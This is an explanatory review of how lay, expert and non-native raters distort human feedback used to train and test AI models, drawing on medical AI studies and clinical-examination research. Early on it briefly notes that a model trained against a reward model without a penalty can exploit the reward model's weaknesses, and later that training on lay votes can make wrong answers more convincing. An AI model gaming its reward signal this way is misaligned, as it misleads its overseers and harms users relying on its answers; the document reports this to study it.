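# How evaluator expertise and language background distort human feedback on specialist AI outputs

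## How human ratings train AI models and how rating error is measured

Developers rely on people to judge the text that large language models generate, and they use these judgements to train and test the models. A rater reads one or more answers to a question and either picks the best or scores each one. Almost any careful reader can judge answers to everyday questions, but an answer about drug doses or chest pain is harder to judge. The person judging it may be a lay rater, who has no professional training in the subject, or a non-native rater, who is judging material in a language other than their first. A domain expert, such as a physician for a medical answer, knows more, but experts also make errors and often disagree with one another. Training can carry any of these errors into a model's behaviour.

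### From two answers to a trained model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes three stages. First, developers take a model that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and fine-tune it on good answers that people wrote. Next, they show raters two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these recorded choices, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely a rater should be to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally, developers adjust the original model so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. They include the penalty because the reward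 model only approximates what people want, and a model trained without it can end up exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

One of the survey's examples comes from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback on chatbot answers. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised the user to check a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer. Someone who followed South African politics would have picked it because it was correct, while someone who knew nothing about the subject might have picked it because it sounded careful. The preference data would look the same either way. That does no harm here, but if the careful-sounding answer were wrong, the two raters would choose differently, and the reward model would learn from whichever one the developer had hired.

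Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference data. The raters' errors remain in that data.

Ratings are also used outside this pipeline. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, point to safety classifiers (programs that sort safe text from unsafe), benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and red-teaming (deliberately probing a model for harmful behaviour). Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, note that developers also use human labels to train and align LLM judges, the language models that score other models' answers. If similar people supply the training data and the test scores, a fault they all overlook can enter the model and go undetected in testing. This is hard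 to spot from published work, because Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no figure for how far their raters agreed.

### What distinguishes one rater from another

People who describe raters as "qualified" often don't distinguish between subject knowledge, rating experience, first language, fluency, country of residence and the language of the answer. These factors can vary independently. For example, a cardiologist in Warsaw may know the subject thoroughly and read English fluently as a second language but have never used a rubric (a written list of criteria) to score anything, while a native English speaker in Leeds may have rated ten thousand chatbot answers without knowing any cardiology.

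Knowing a subject well does not guarantee skill at scoring. Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues (2026) report in *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* on courses that taught 751 pathologists from 63 countries to score PD-L1, a protein on tumour cells whose level guides the choice of lung cancer treatment. The pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells on a slide that stained for the protein. After instruction, 30% of them still fell short of the 85% agreement that the course required.

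Country of residence can be confounded with other factors, such as how strict the examiners are. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, studied the clinical examination for membership of the Royal Colleges of Physicians in the UK. Candidates at centres abroad often pass at lower rates, but the most experienced British examiners travel to those centres, and in this examination more experienced examiners were also stricter. A comparison of pass rates by country would therefore reflect both the candidates' performance and the examiners' strictness.

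A study can use the same raters throughout and vary only the language of the answers. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, six models answered the same 30 clinical cases in English and in Polish, and the same two experts scored all 360 answers. A gap between the English and Polish scores therefore cannot come from using different raters for each language, although a rater may read one language more easily than the other.

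These distinctions matter in practice because of how the AI industry hires raters. According to Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, large testing companies employ big pools of highly trained raters, many of whom rate as a career. AI developers, by contrast, often hire from crowdsourcing sites or through annotation companies that bring in subject experts for temporary projects. Those pools can be small, so a few unusual raters can shift the results.

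### Random error, severity and case-dependent error

Random error varies from one rating to the next. On the second day of the longer PD-L1 course, the pathologists rescored 15 of the first day's cases under new labels. Treatment decisions depend on whether at least half of the tumour cells show staining, and 8.6% of the 4,441 repeat readings fell on the other side of that threshold from the first reading. Of these, 171 moved up and 207 moved down, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Averaging many readings reduces this kind of error.

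Preferences between AI answers seem much less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. Where they had found one answer only slightly better, they repeated their choice in 17 of 29 cases, not much more often than chance. The sample is tiny, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also documents cases in existing datasets, including PRISM, of the same person giving scores at least 15 points apart to closely similar questions and answers.

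Severity is a rater's steady tendency to score lower or higher than others do. Medical examiners call severe raters hawks and lenient ones doves. McManus and colleagues studied severity in a British medical examination where two examiners watch the same candidate and patient together but mark independently, so a steady gap between their marks must come from the examiners. Across 10,145 candidates and 1,259 examiners, they attributed 12% of the variation in their model's main effects to examiner severity, 87% to the candidates and 1% to the stations (the separate clinical tasks). Adjusting for severity would have passed 2.6% of candidates who had failed and failed 1.5% who had passed. Averaging more marks from the same examiner does not remove this error, because severity shifts that examiner's marks in the same direction.

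Raters can also be strict because of a considered opinion. Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI answers to mental health messages. The most lenient averaged 4.19 on a five-point scale and the strictest 3.64. The gap was widest on whether an answer made the AI's limits clear. The strictest psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 on this measure, and explained in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient accepted a suggestion to seek professional help, so averaging their scores produces a standard that neither holds.

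Case-dependent error appears only with some material. Three reference experts put the staining on one PD-L1 slide, case 57, at 60%. The course participants averaged 44.6%, and nearly half of them placed the slide below the 50% line. They were generally good readers, since 87.3% of all readings fell on the same side of that line as the reference. Unless the three experts were wrong, something about this slide led many participants to underestimate the staining. Adding another 700 pathologists with the same training would probably have made the average more precise but left it about as low.

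Which rating errors matter depends on how the ratings are used. A harsh rater who marks down two answers equally still picks the same winner, so harshness has little effect on preference data, but it can badly distort benchmark scores. Overlooking a wrong dose in one of the two answers, however, can reverse the rater's choice.

### Measuring agreement and accuracy

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) distinguishes reliability, which is agreement between raters, from validity, which is a rater's agreement with a gold standard. Reliability is far easier to measure because it needs only a second rater.

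The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters agree. It flatters them when nearly everything passes, because two people who pass almost everything will agree most of the time whether or not they read carefully. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

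Suppose Anna and Ben judge the same 100 answers. Both pass 80 and both fail 5. Anna alone passes 8 and Ben alone passes the other 7, so they agree on 85%. Anna passes 88 answers in all and Ben 87. If each passed answers at random at those rates, both would pass an answer with probability 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.7656, and both would fail it with probability 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.0156. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.7812, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31.

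Shankar and Bangdiwala give a table with the same 85% agreement, but with 40 items that both raters pass and 45 that both fail, and its kappa is 0.70. Statisticians call the contrast a paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces it to cases where one outcome is very common or a rater strongly favours one outcome. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic instead, which stays much closer to the raw agreement. For rating AI answers, the low kappa may be the more useful warning. Anna and Ben both failed only five of the 20 answers that either of them failed, so 85% is a misleading summary of how well they did if the purpose is to catch bad answers.

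For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from a stated source, usually real differences between the things rated. Jafari and colleagues obtained an ICC of 0.269 for a single psychiatrist's rating, so about 27% of the variation reflected differences between the answers and the rest was disagreement and measurement error. A common guideline treats values below 0.40 as poor and values of 0.75 or more as excellent. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the ICC to 0.525. The two experts in the English and Polish study reached 0.972 when they scored diagnostic answers, so specialists can agree closely on some tasks. However careful the raters are, the ICC drops if all the answers are about equally good, because there is little real variation between them.

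Kappa and the ICC measure agreement between raters, so neither can show that the raters are right. If two lay raters overlook the same dangerous dose, they count as agreeing under kappa. In the ICC, an error that all the raters share on an answer counts as a real feature of that answer. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) notes that several raters of online comments can agree closely on a biased assessment. Disagreement doesn't prove carelessness either. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined physicians' grades of AI answers for HealthBench, a medical test set, and attributed most of their disagreement to the individual case and very little to who the physician was.

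Researchers measure a rater's accuracy against a reference standard, using sensitivity, the share of real faults the rater detects, and specificity, the share of faultless items the rater passes. If ten of 100 answers are faulty, a rater who passes all 100 is right 90% of the time, with a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of zero. The same measures apply to any feature a rater should notice. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of AI emotional support, lay raters voting by majority noticed 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two experts had both marked, a sensitivity of 60%, with a specificity of 86%. The reliability of both measures depends on the reference standard, which in medicine is often the agreed opinion of a few specialists.

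### Separating the sources of variation

Generalizability theory divides the variation in a set of scores among its possible sources. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, explain it with the OSCE (objective structured clinical examination), in which students perform clinical tasks at timed stations. A mark may depend on the student, the examiner, the person playing the patient and the case. The analysis estimates how much each contributes to the variation in marks.

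*Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* applied the theory to senior doctors' ratings of trainees in ear, nose and throat surgery. Differences between trainees accounted for 26.9% of the variation, and raters' general severity for 10.8%. Another 10.4% came from raters being stricter or kinder with some trainees than with others, and 40.1% was left unexplained at the level of the single encounter. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, ten faculty members made the estimates used to set an examination's pass mark. Judges' severity accounted for 16.4% of the variation in these estimates, and the combination of judge and question, together with random error, accounted for 65.25%. The method also projected that the reliability coefficient would rise from 0.530 with four judges to 0.849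 with twenty.

Ratings of AI answers can depend just as much on the rater. In *Comparative Evaluation and Performance of Large Language Models*, a study of advice on infection control, differences between evaluators accounted for 29.9% to 47.8% of the variation in ratings, depending on the criterion, while the clinical scenario accounted for less than 3%.

The many-facet Rasch model goes further and estimates a severity for each rater, which analysts can then use to correct the scores. For an examination, its equation is:

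$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \text{ability} - \text{task difficulty} - \text{rater severity} - \text{step difficulty}_k$$

$P_k$ is the probability that the rater gives score $k$, and $P_{k-1}$ the probability of the score just below. The left side is the log-odds of the higher score. Zero means even odds, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The model includes step difficulty because moving from "fail" to "pass" may be harder than moving from "pass" to "clear pass". Suppose a candidate has ability 1, and the task and step both have difficulty 0. With a dove of severity −0.5, the log-odds are 1.5, so when the rater gives one of the two adjacent scores, it is the higher one 82% of the time. With a hawk of severity +0.5, it is the higher one 62% of the time. For AI outputs, answer quality replaces ability and the rating criterion replaces the task. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge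 Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the model to human raters and LLM judges separately.

The estimates require different groups of raters to score some of the same answers. If two groups score entirely different answers, nobody can tell whether lower scores from one group reflect harsher raters or worse answers.

Raters can still differ in severity after training. Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, analysed a German language test whose raters were all experienced teachers, licensed and monitored. The range of severity among the 29 writing raters was about a third as wide as the range of ability among the examinees. Two examinees with the same raw score of 4.50 had scores of 4.85 and 4.03 after adjustment for rater severity, and adjustment would have changed the final level for 13.5% of examinees who took the writing section.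 A single severity figure per rater was also a simplification, because more than a third of the rater-criterion pairings departed substantially from the statistical model's prediction. A rater could be strict about grammar, for example, and lenient about content.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the statistical model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected from 15 trained raters. On raw averages, T5 led the other AI systems. After adjustment for rater severity, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. Unusually harsh raters had scored one of the two. The researchers call the work a proof of concept. The correction is limited because it measures each rater's severity only relative to the other raters. If all 15 had missed the same false statement in a summary, the adjusted score would still have been too high.

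## What lay readers miss in medical answers from AI

A group of raters is most likely to miss a false statement when none of them knows the subject. Suppose an answer about a drug recommends checking its level in the blood every two weeks. To judge that advice, a rater has to know how quickly the drug can become toxic. A lay rater who doesn't know this will probably score the answer on whether it is easy to follow and responds to the question, and on how confident and kind it sounds. That works when the clearest and warmest answers are also the most accurate. But if this drug can become toxic within days, a patient who follows the advice could be harmed before the first test.

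### Judging by tone and presentation

Lay readers tend to like how language models write. For *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (2025), Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall took 65 patients' questions from an online forum, each with one reply from a physician and one from ChatGPT. They showed each of 1,454 US adults one question with one reply and asked them to imagine being the patient. Among participants who believed a physician had written the reply, ChatGPT's replies averaged 4.19 out of 5 for quality of information and the physicians' replies 3.22. For trust, the averages were 3.94 and 3.12. Participants who believed a chatbot had written the reply gave lower scores, but they also rated ChatGPT's replies higher than the physicians'.

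Research assistants who did not know the source of the replies then coded their wording. They found more reassurance, more acknowledgement of the patient's feelings and a clearer structure in ChatGPT's replies, while the physicians' replies seemed far more hurried. Nobody checked whether the medical content was correct. ChatGPT's replies may also have been better in substance, since the coders found more biomedical information in them. But the scores for quality of information followed the same pattern as the scores for bedside manner, and lay readers have little way to judge the information separately from the manner.

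In one exchange, a 28-year-old awaiting tests for a narrowed aorta had read that people who go without treatment in infancy live to 35 on average. The physician explained that the figure describes people who never get treatment, and named the scan that would confirm the diagnosis. ChatGPT acknowledged the patient's anxiety, described the condition in general terms and recommended seeing a cardiologist, which the patient was already doing. It never mentioned the life expectancy figure. The patient could notice this omission because the figure had caused the alarm, but most omissions are harder to notice.

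### Why omissions are the hardest faults to see

Readers can sometimes catch a false statement because it contradicts something they know or have read elsewhere. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares LLM judges with clinicians, points out that an omission gives no such signal. Its example is an answer that correctly describes a drug's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction with another drug. To notice the gap, a reader would need to know already what a complete answer contains, and someone who knew that would have less reason to ask.

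Omissions are also common. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, with rubrics that physicians wrote for medical questions. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points they lost, and stated errors accounted for 11%. They did much better on emergencies, recommending care with appropriate urgency for 94.9% of 413 questions that called for it.

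A general check for errors can also miss many of them. A broad check found no factual error in 93.4% of the overviews. For 2,065 questions, physicians had named in advance a specific false or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, such as the two-week blood test for a fast-acting toxic drug. On those questions, 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim, as did 28% of the overviews that had passed the broad check. Naming the error in advance made it much easier to find. Lay raters are asked only whether an answer is "accurate", and they lack the medical training to know which specific errors to look for.

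Even language models, which are trained on far more medical text than any lay rater has read, have difficulty deciding which gaps in an answer matter. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* reports that when LLM judges passed an answer that clinicians considered incomplete, they had missed the gap entirely in 49–77% of cases. When the judges wrongly marked an answer as incomplete, they had usually flagged the absence of something inessential.

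### Endorsement in emotional support

Lay readers can also miss a fault that is visible in the text. *What Users Cannot See* looked for three behaviours in AI replies to people in distress: soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the person's account of who is to blame or what someone else intended). If a user complains about a friend, the reply "They clearly don't respect you" is an endorsement, because it states a guess about the friend's motives as a fact. Such a reply could entrench a mistaken and painful belief while sounding supportive.

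GPT-5.6 wrote about 9,000 replies to roughly 3,000 Reddit posts, answering each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The friend and therapist replies both soothed more than the plain ones, but the friend replies endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist replies endorsed less and reframed more.

Two annotators with clinical training then rated 60 of the replies, and 94 US adults without that role rated those 60 and 30 others. Each adult read one post and rated its three replies using a plain-language version of the annotators' rubric, so each reply received about three lay ratings. Where the two annotators agreed, the researchers compared their verdict with the majority lay verdict.

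| Behaviour | Expert–expert agreement (weighted kappa) | Lay–lay agreement (ICC) | Lay majority: sensitivity | Lay majority: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% | 86% |

The two agreement columns use different statistics and different sets of replies, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. Agreement was lowest on endorsement in both columns, and lay readers of the same reply barely agreed on how much it endorsed.

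The lay majority caught 60% of endorsements and wrongly flagged 14% of the cases without one. If 200 of 1,000 answers endorsed a user's account, the lay majority would catch 120 of them and miss 80, and it would also flag 112 of the 800 sound answers. (The study counted separate kinds of endorsement within a reply, but this example treats each case as one answer for simplicity.) A developer who removed every flagged answer would discard 232, barely half of them for good reason, and keep 80 that should have been removed. The 60% comes from only 30 cases, and its confidence interval runs from 42% to 75%, so the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 116.

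Even the experts found endorsement difficult to judge. Their kappa was 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), and endorsement is sometimes appropriate, for example when someone really has treated the user badly. But the test made the lay raters' task easier, because it counted only cases that both experts had marked, which were probably the clearer ones, and because the raters were told what to look for. Raters who simply pick the better of two answers get no such prompt. When the same participants scored the replies' helpfulness from 0 to 4, the friend averaged 2.87 and the therapist 2.78, a difference too small to show that the two treated the user's beliefs in opposite ways.

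Experts and lay people also judge empathy between humans differently. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts and a larger group of crowdworkers rate 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The crowdworkers gave higher average scores on 18 of 21 measures. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts found this dismissive because it treated the other person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed with them, but the others marked it as validating, as showing understanding or as encouraging the person to say more.

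Averaging the crowdworkers' scores did not raise them to the experts' level of agreement, and on one set of conversations an hour of training did not either, so the errors look systematic. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters give credit for good intentions, while experts judge the words themselves.

### Trust in inaccurate answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether lay people can tell medically accurate answers from inaccurate ones. The journal *NEJM AI* published it in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers collected 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians reply to the public, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "maybe" as a middle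 option. Their combined judgments put 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group.

The researchers ran three experiments with about 100 online participants each. In the second, 96 people imagined themselves as the patient and each read ten questions with answers, without knowing who had written the answers. These were drawn from 30 replies by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

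| Lay rating | Doctors' replies | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' replies, and their intention to follow the advice did not differ significantly among the three groups. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and about as confident when wrong as when right.

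For preference data, the comparison between the two AI groups matters most. Lay readers trusted the more accurate AI answers more, but only by 0.20 points, and individual ratings varied by about a point around each average. If ratings like these determined which of two answers a person preferred, and were normally distributed, the more accurate answer would be chosen about 56% of the time. This is a rough calculation from ratings of separate questions, but it suggests that the signal would be faint.

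The low-accuracy label is also less reliable than it sounds. Three "maybe" verdicts and one "yes" were enough to put an answer in that group, so it could include answers that no physician had called wrong. The physicians also knew that they were rating AI answers, and they marked them well below the doctors' replies. Six other physicians who rated both without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy. Because the two panels contained different people, knowing the source may not explain the whole difference, but some of the lay participants' trust may have been deserved. Still, those participants had no way to check whether the answers they trusted were accurate.

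In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated how three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, answered 30 patients' questions from Reddit. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and put ChatGPT first for accuracy and completeness. The lay raters scored all three favourably, with little difference between them.

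The five physicians and ten lay participants rated different things, so the difference in their ratings doesn't necessarily show that the lay participants missed what the physicians saw. The physicians scored logic, accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, while the lay participants scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easily they could act on the answer. Three answers can be equally easy to understand but differ in accuracy. The researchers had also capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its completeness scores.

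The ten lay raters don't represent patients in general, since they were about 25 years old on average, nine lived in Europe and half were studying for a bachelor's degree. In the study, lay raters tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete, whereas lay trust in Gemini's answers rose with physician-rated accuracy. With only 30 questions per model, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be significant at the usual threshold. Five physician scales, three lay scales and three models allow 45 such correlations, and about two of them would be significant by chance. At most, the study gives a reason to run a larger one in which both groups answer the same questions.

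### Agreeing on the better answer but not on its errors

Some evidence, however, suggests that a rater doesn't need deep expertise to choose the better answer. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT 3.5 with the drug information service of Hannover Medical School on 70 real queries, nearly all from physicians. Three doctors judged the answers. The "beginner", with one year of professional experience, preferred the service's answer on 69 queries, the "advanced" evaluator, with four years, on 68, and the "expert", a specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23 years, on all 70.

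They agreed much less about errors. The beginner found false information in 45.7% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 32.9% and the expert in 55.7%. Krichevsky and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two raters. It was 0.943 for preference and 0.486 for errors. The formula compares observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

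$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The published alpha for preference, 0.943, can be reconstructed from the votes. The evaluators cast 210 votes, three of them for the chatbot. If those three were on different queries, each conflicted with the other two evaluators' votes, which makes six disagreements among the 210 pairs of votes on the same query, a rate of 0.0286. The researchers had labelled the answers A and B at random, so chance would produce disagreement about half the time. Alpha is then 1 − 0.0286/0.5, or 0.943.

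Such strong agreement can arise even if the evaluators notice different things. One may dislike an answer because it gives a wrong dose, another because it ignores the patient's kidney disease and a third because it rambles, and all three will vote the same way. To flag an error, an evaluator has to spot a particular statement and know that it is false. The expert flagged 39 of the chatbot's answers and the advanced evaluator, a doctor with four years' experience, flagged 23, so the advanced evaluator did not flag at least 16 answers that the expert considered wrong. Some of the disagreement was about definitions, since the evaluators partly counted omissions as errors.

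A pharmacologist would easily spot the chatbot's worst mistakes. It described tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. Most lay readers would have no reason to doubt either statement. The worst faults in the physicians' answers were all omissions, such as failing to mention the bleeding risk of taking aspirin with the blood thinner tinzaparin.

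The study can't show how error detection grows with experience, because it had only one evaluator at each level and the beginner reported more errors than the advanced evaluator. No one established which of the reported errors were real. All three evaluators were doctors, so their near-unanimous preferences are not direct evidence about lay raters. They also recognised almost every chatbot answer as AI-written, which may have influenced their votes.

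Even so, the results contrast sharply with those of Ruben and colleagues. In Hannover, the chatbot's answers had a median length of 186 words and the physicians' answers 77, and the doctors overwhelmingly chose the shorter ones. Lay participants in the forum study favoured the chatbot over physicians who seemed hurried. The raters' knowledge is only one possible explanation for the difference, because forum replies differ greatly from answers that a senior hospital physician has approved.

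High agreement on preference is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked the facts. The gap between the answers in Hannover was so wide that a doctor could miss several errors and still choose the better one. When two answers differ by a single error, the low alpha for errors suggests that even doctors would often disagree about which is better.

### Clarity and usefulness

Lay people may be the right judges of whether an AI's medical answer is clear and useful, since patients will read it, but their helpfulness ratings alone can make a model seem much closer to clinicians than it is. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), Singhal and colleagues at Google tested Med-PaLM, an early medical language model. They had clinicians judge accuracy, omissions and possible harm, and asked lay raters only whether an answer addressed the question and how helpful it was. The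 lay raters found 80.3% of Med-PaLM's answers helpful, compared with 91.1% of answers by clinicians. The clinicians found incorrect or inappropriate content in 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers, compared with 1.4% of answers by clinicians.

The case for lay judges is strongest when the developer wants to measure the reader's own experience. Physicians may not notice that a thorough answer has become hard to follow, and consumers have sometimes reported more bias in health answers than experts did. Kumar and colleagues compared some of their crowdworker and expert ratings with those of the people who had asked for support. The crowdworkers came closer than the experts to the support-seekers' ratings on six of nine measures, and the median kappa was 0.33 for the crowdworkers and 0.11 for the experts. The researchers acknowledge that both the crowdworkers and the support-seekers may simply have been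 generous, but the experts' stricter standard may be the wrong one for judging whether someone felt understood.

A lay reader's opinion is an imperfect measure even of clarity. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, recruited 150 people without medical training to read plain-language summaries of scientific papers, some written by people and the rest by language models. The readers rated each summary for simplicity, coherence and other qualities, then answered multiple-choice questions about its content. They rated the two kinds of summary similarly, with the human versions ahead on only one comparison. But they answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human versions, even though standard readability formulas scored the AI summaries as easier to read.

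Readers who rated a summary higher also tended to do slightly better on questions about it, and this held for all five qualities they rated. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a normalised test score about 0.04 to 0.05 higher. Lay readers are the right people to show whether an answer is clear, but a developer learns more by testing what they understood than by asking whether they found it easy.

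Lay raters can't judge usefulness on their own, because it depends on both whether a person could act on the advice and whether acting on it would help. They can often judge the first, but the second requires medical knowledge. A lay rater could correctly describe the two-week blood test as clear and easy to follow even though a pharmacologist could correctly describe it as dangerous. A single vote for the "more useful" answer merges the two judgements, and when voters can make only the first, training on their votes can make wrong answers more convincing.

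## Doctors, lay examiners and language teachers as judges of clinical performance

Medical schools have a staffing problem much like the one AI developers face, because they need thousands of judgements about clinical work and the doctors best placed to make them have little time. Some schools have therefore tried other examiners, including actors, health care workers and doctors from other specialties. In the most useful trials, two kinds of examiner scored the same performance.

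### How an OSCE station is scored

Many of the timed stations in an OSCE use a simulated patient, a person trained to play the same patient for every student. The examiner fills in a checklist, gives a global rating, or does both. A checklist breaks the task into separate actions, and the examiner records whether, or how well, the student performed each one. For a global rating, the examiner judges overall quality on a scale and has to decide what counts towards it.

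Schleicher, Leitner and colleagues (2017), in *Examiner effect on the objective structured clinical exam*, used both a checklist and a global rating at five German medical schools. Students had five minutes to examine a knee or shoulder and explain what they were doing. The checklist covered knowledge and technique, with three possible marks for each item. The global rating covered how the student dealt with the patient, with five items on five-step scales. The checklist counted for two-thirds of the mark and the global rating for one-third.

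Examiners can mark the same students differently even when they use a checklist. One reference examiner visited every school and scored the students alongside the local examiners. At all four schools with comparable forms, the local examiners gave higher average checklist marks than he did, and at two schools some of the gaps reached 10–15%. The local examiners' clinical experience was not consistently related to their marks. The reference examiner was still training as a specialist but had examined many students, and Schleicher and colleagues suspect this made him stricter.

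They also report low agreement between the examiners (Kendall's W from 0.158 to 0.387), but these values are hard to interpret. For two examiners, W is 0.5 when their rankings are unrelated, so values this low would mean that they tended to rank the students in opposite orders. The gaps between the examiners' averages are safer evidence.

### Simulated patients and physicians

*Agreement between simulated patients and faculty* (Yousuf and Yousuf, 2019) compared three kinds of examiner at a medical college in Karachi. Thirty-two trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology completed six stations that tested communication, with tasks such as telling a woman that her baby was stillborn. At each station, a specialist in the field, a faculty member from another field and the simulated patient all scored the same conversation. The specialists' marks averaged 49.2, the other faculty members' 53.7 and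 the simulated patients' 65.2.

Despite these gaps, the three groups put the trainees in much the same order. The correlation between any two of them was 0.84 or 0.85. The published ICCs, all above 0.9, look more impressive but add little. They match what the standard formula gives for the average of two examiners whose scores correlate at 0.84:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.84}{1 + 0.84} \approx 0.91$$

The result does not depend on how far apart the two examiners' averages are. In an examination with a fixed pass mark, a 16-point gap would decide who passed, but like other differences in severity, it would matter much less in preference data.

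The results give some support for using lay people to judge communication, but these six simulated patients were unusually well prepared. All had more than six years' experience of OSCEs and three hours of training for this one. Yousuf and Yousuf cite an earlier Pakistani study of radiology trainees in which less prepared simulated patients gave scores that correlated with the faculty's at only 0.3 to 0.5.

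Physical examination may be harder for a simulated patient to judge. *Can standardized patients replace physicians as OSCE examiners?* (McLaughlin, Gregor and colleagues, 2006) studied 52 medical students in Calgary. Simulated patients scored two stations, on examining the knee and the spleen, and physicians scored six others. Both groups used checklists. The simulated patients' marks averaged 90.4% and the physicians' 82.2%, and the two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.4. The students also took a multiple-choice test of clinical problem-solving. Each extra percentage point in the physicians' marks was associated with a score 0.88 points higher on that test, while the simulated patients' marks had no significant relationship with it.

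McLaughlin and colleagues think the simulated patients' marks predicted the test less well because the simulated patients could not distinguish students who understood the examination deeply from those with only surface knowledge. Generosity alone cannot explain the difference, because adding eight points to every mark would not have changed the students' ranking, and the marks would have predicted the test just as well.

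Other explanations are possible, however, because no station had both kinds of examiner. An average over six stations is more stable than an average over two, so it should predict better regardless of who does the scoring. The physicians' stations also included patients with chest pain, breathlessness and liver disease, and these cases probably required more of the reasoning that the written test measured. And when marks average 90%, it is hard to distinguish good students from very good ones.

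### Agreement on checklists, disagreement on passing

*The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* (Chong, Taylor and colleagues, 2017), a review of examiner bias, reports that trained non-physicians agree well with physicians on checklists but misclassify up to 25% of students on pass or fail. The figure comes from *A comparison of physician examiners and trained assessors* (Humphrey-Murto, Smee and colleagues, 2005). In 2003 the Medical Council of Canada had trained assessors score candidates for its licensing examination alongside physician examiners, at three history-taking stations in four centres. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly overall, although they diverged at some stations in some centres. But the assessors' pass/fail decisions would have misclassified between 14.4% and 25% of candidates.

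The review's summary leaves out some important details. The assessors were health care workers, so the study is weak evidence about people with no medical background. The 25% is the top of a range, and it counts disagreements with a physician. Two physicians would also have disagreed about some candidates, and without knowing how often, nobody can tell how much of the 25% came from a lack of medical knowledge.

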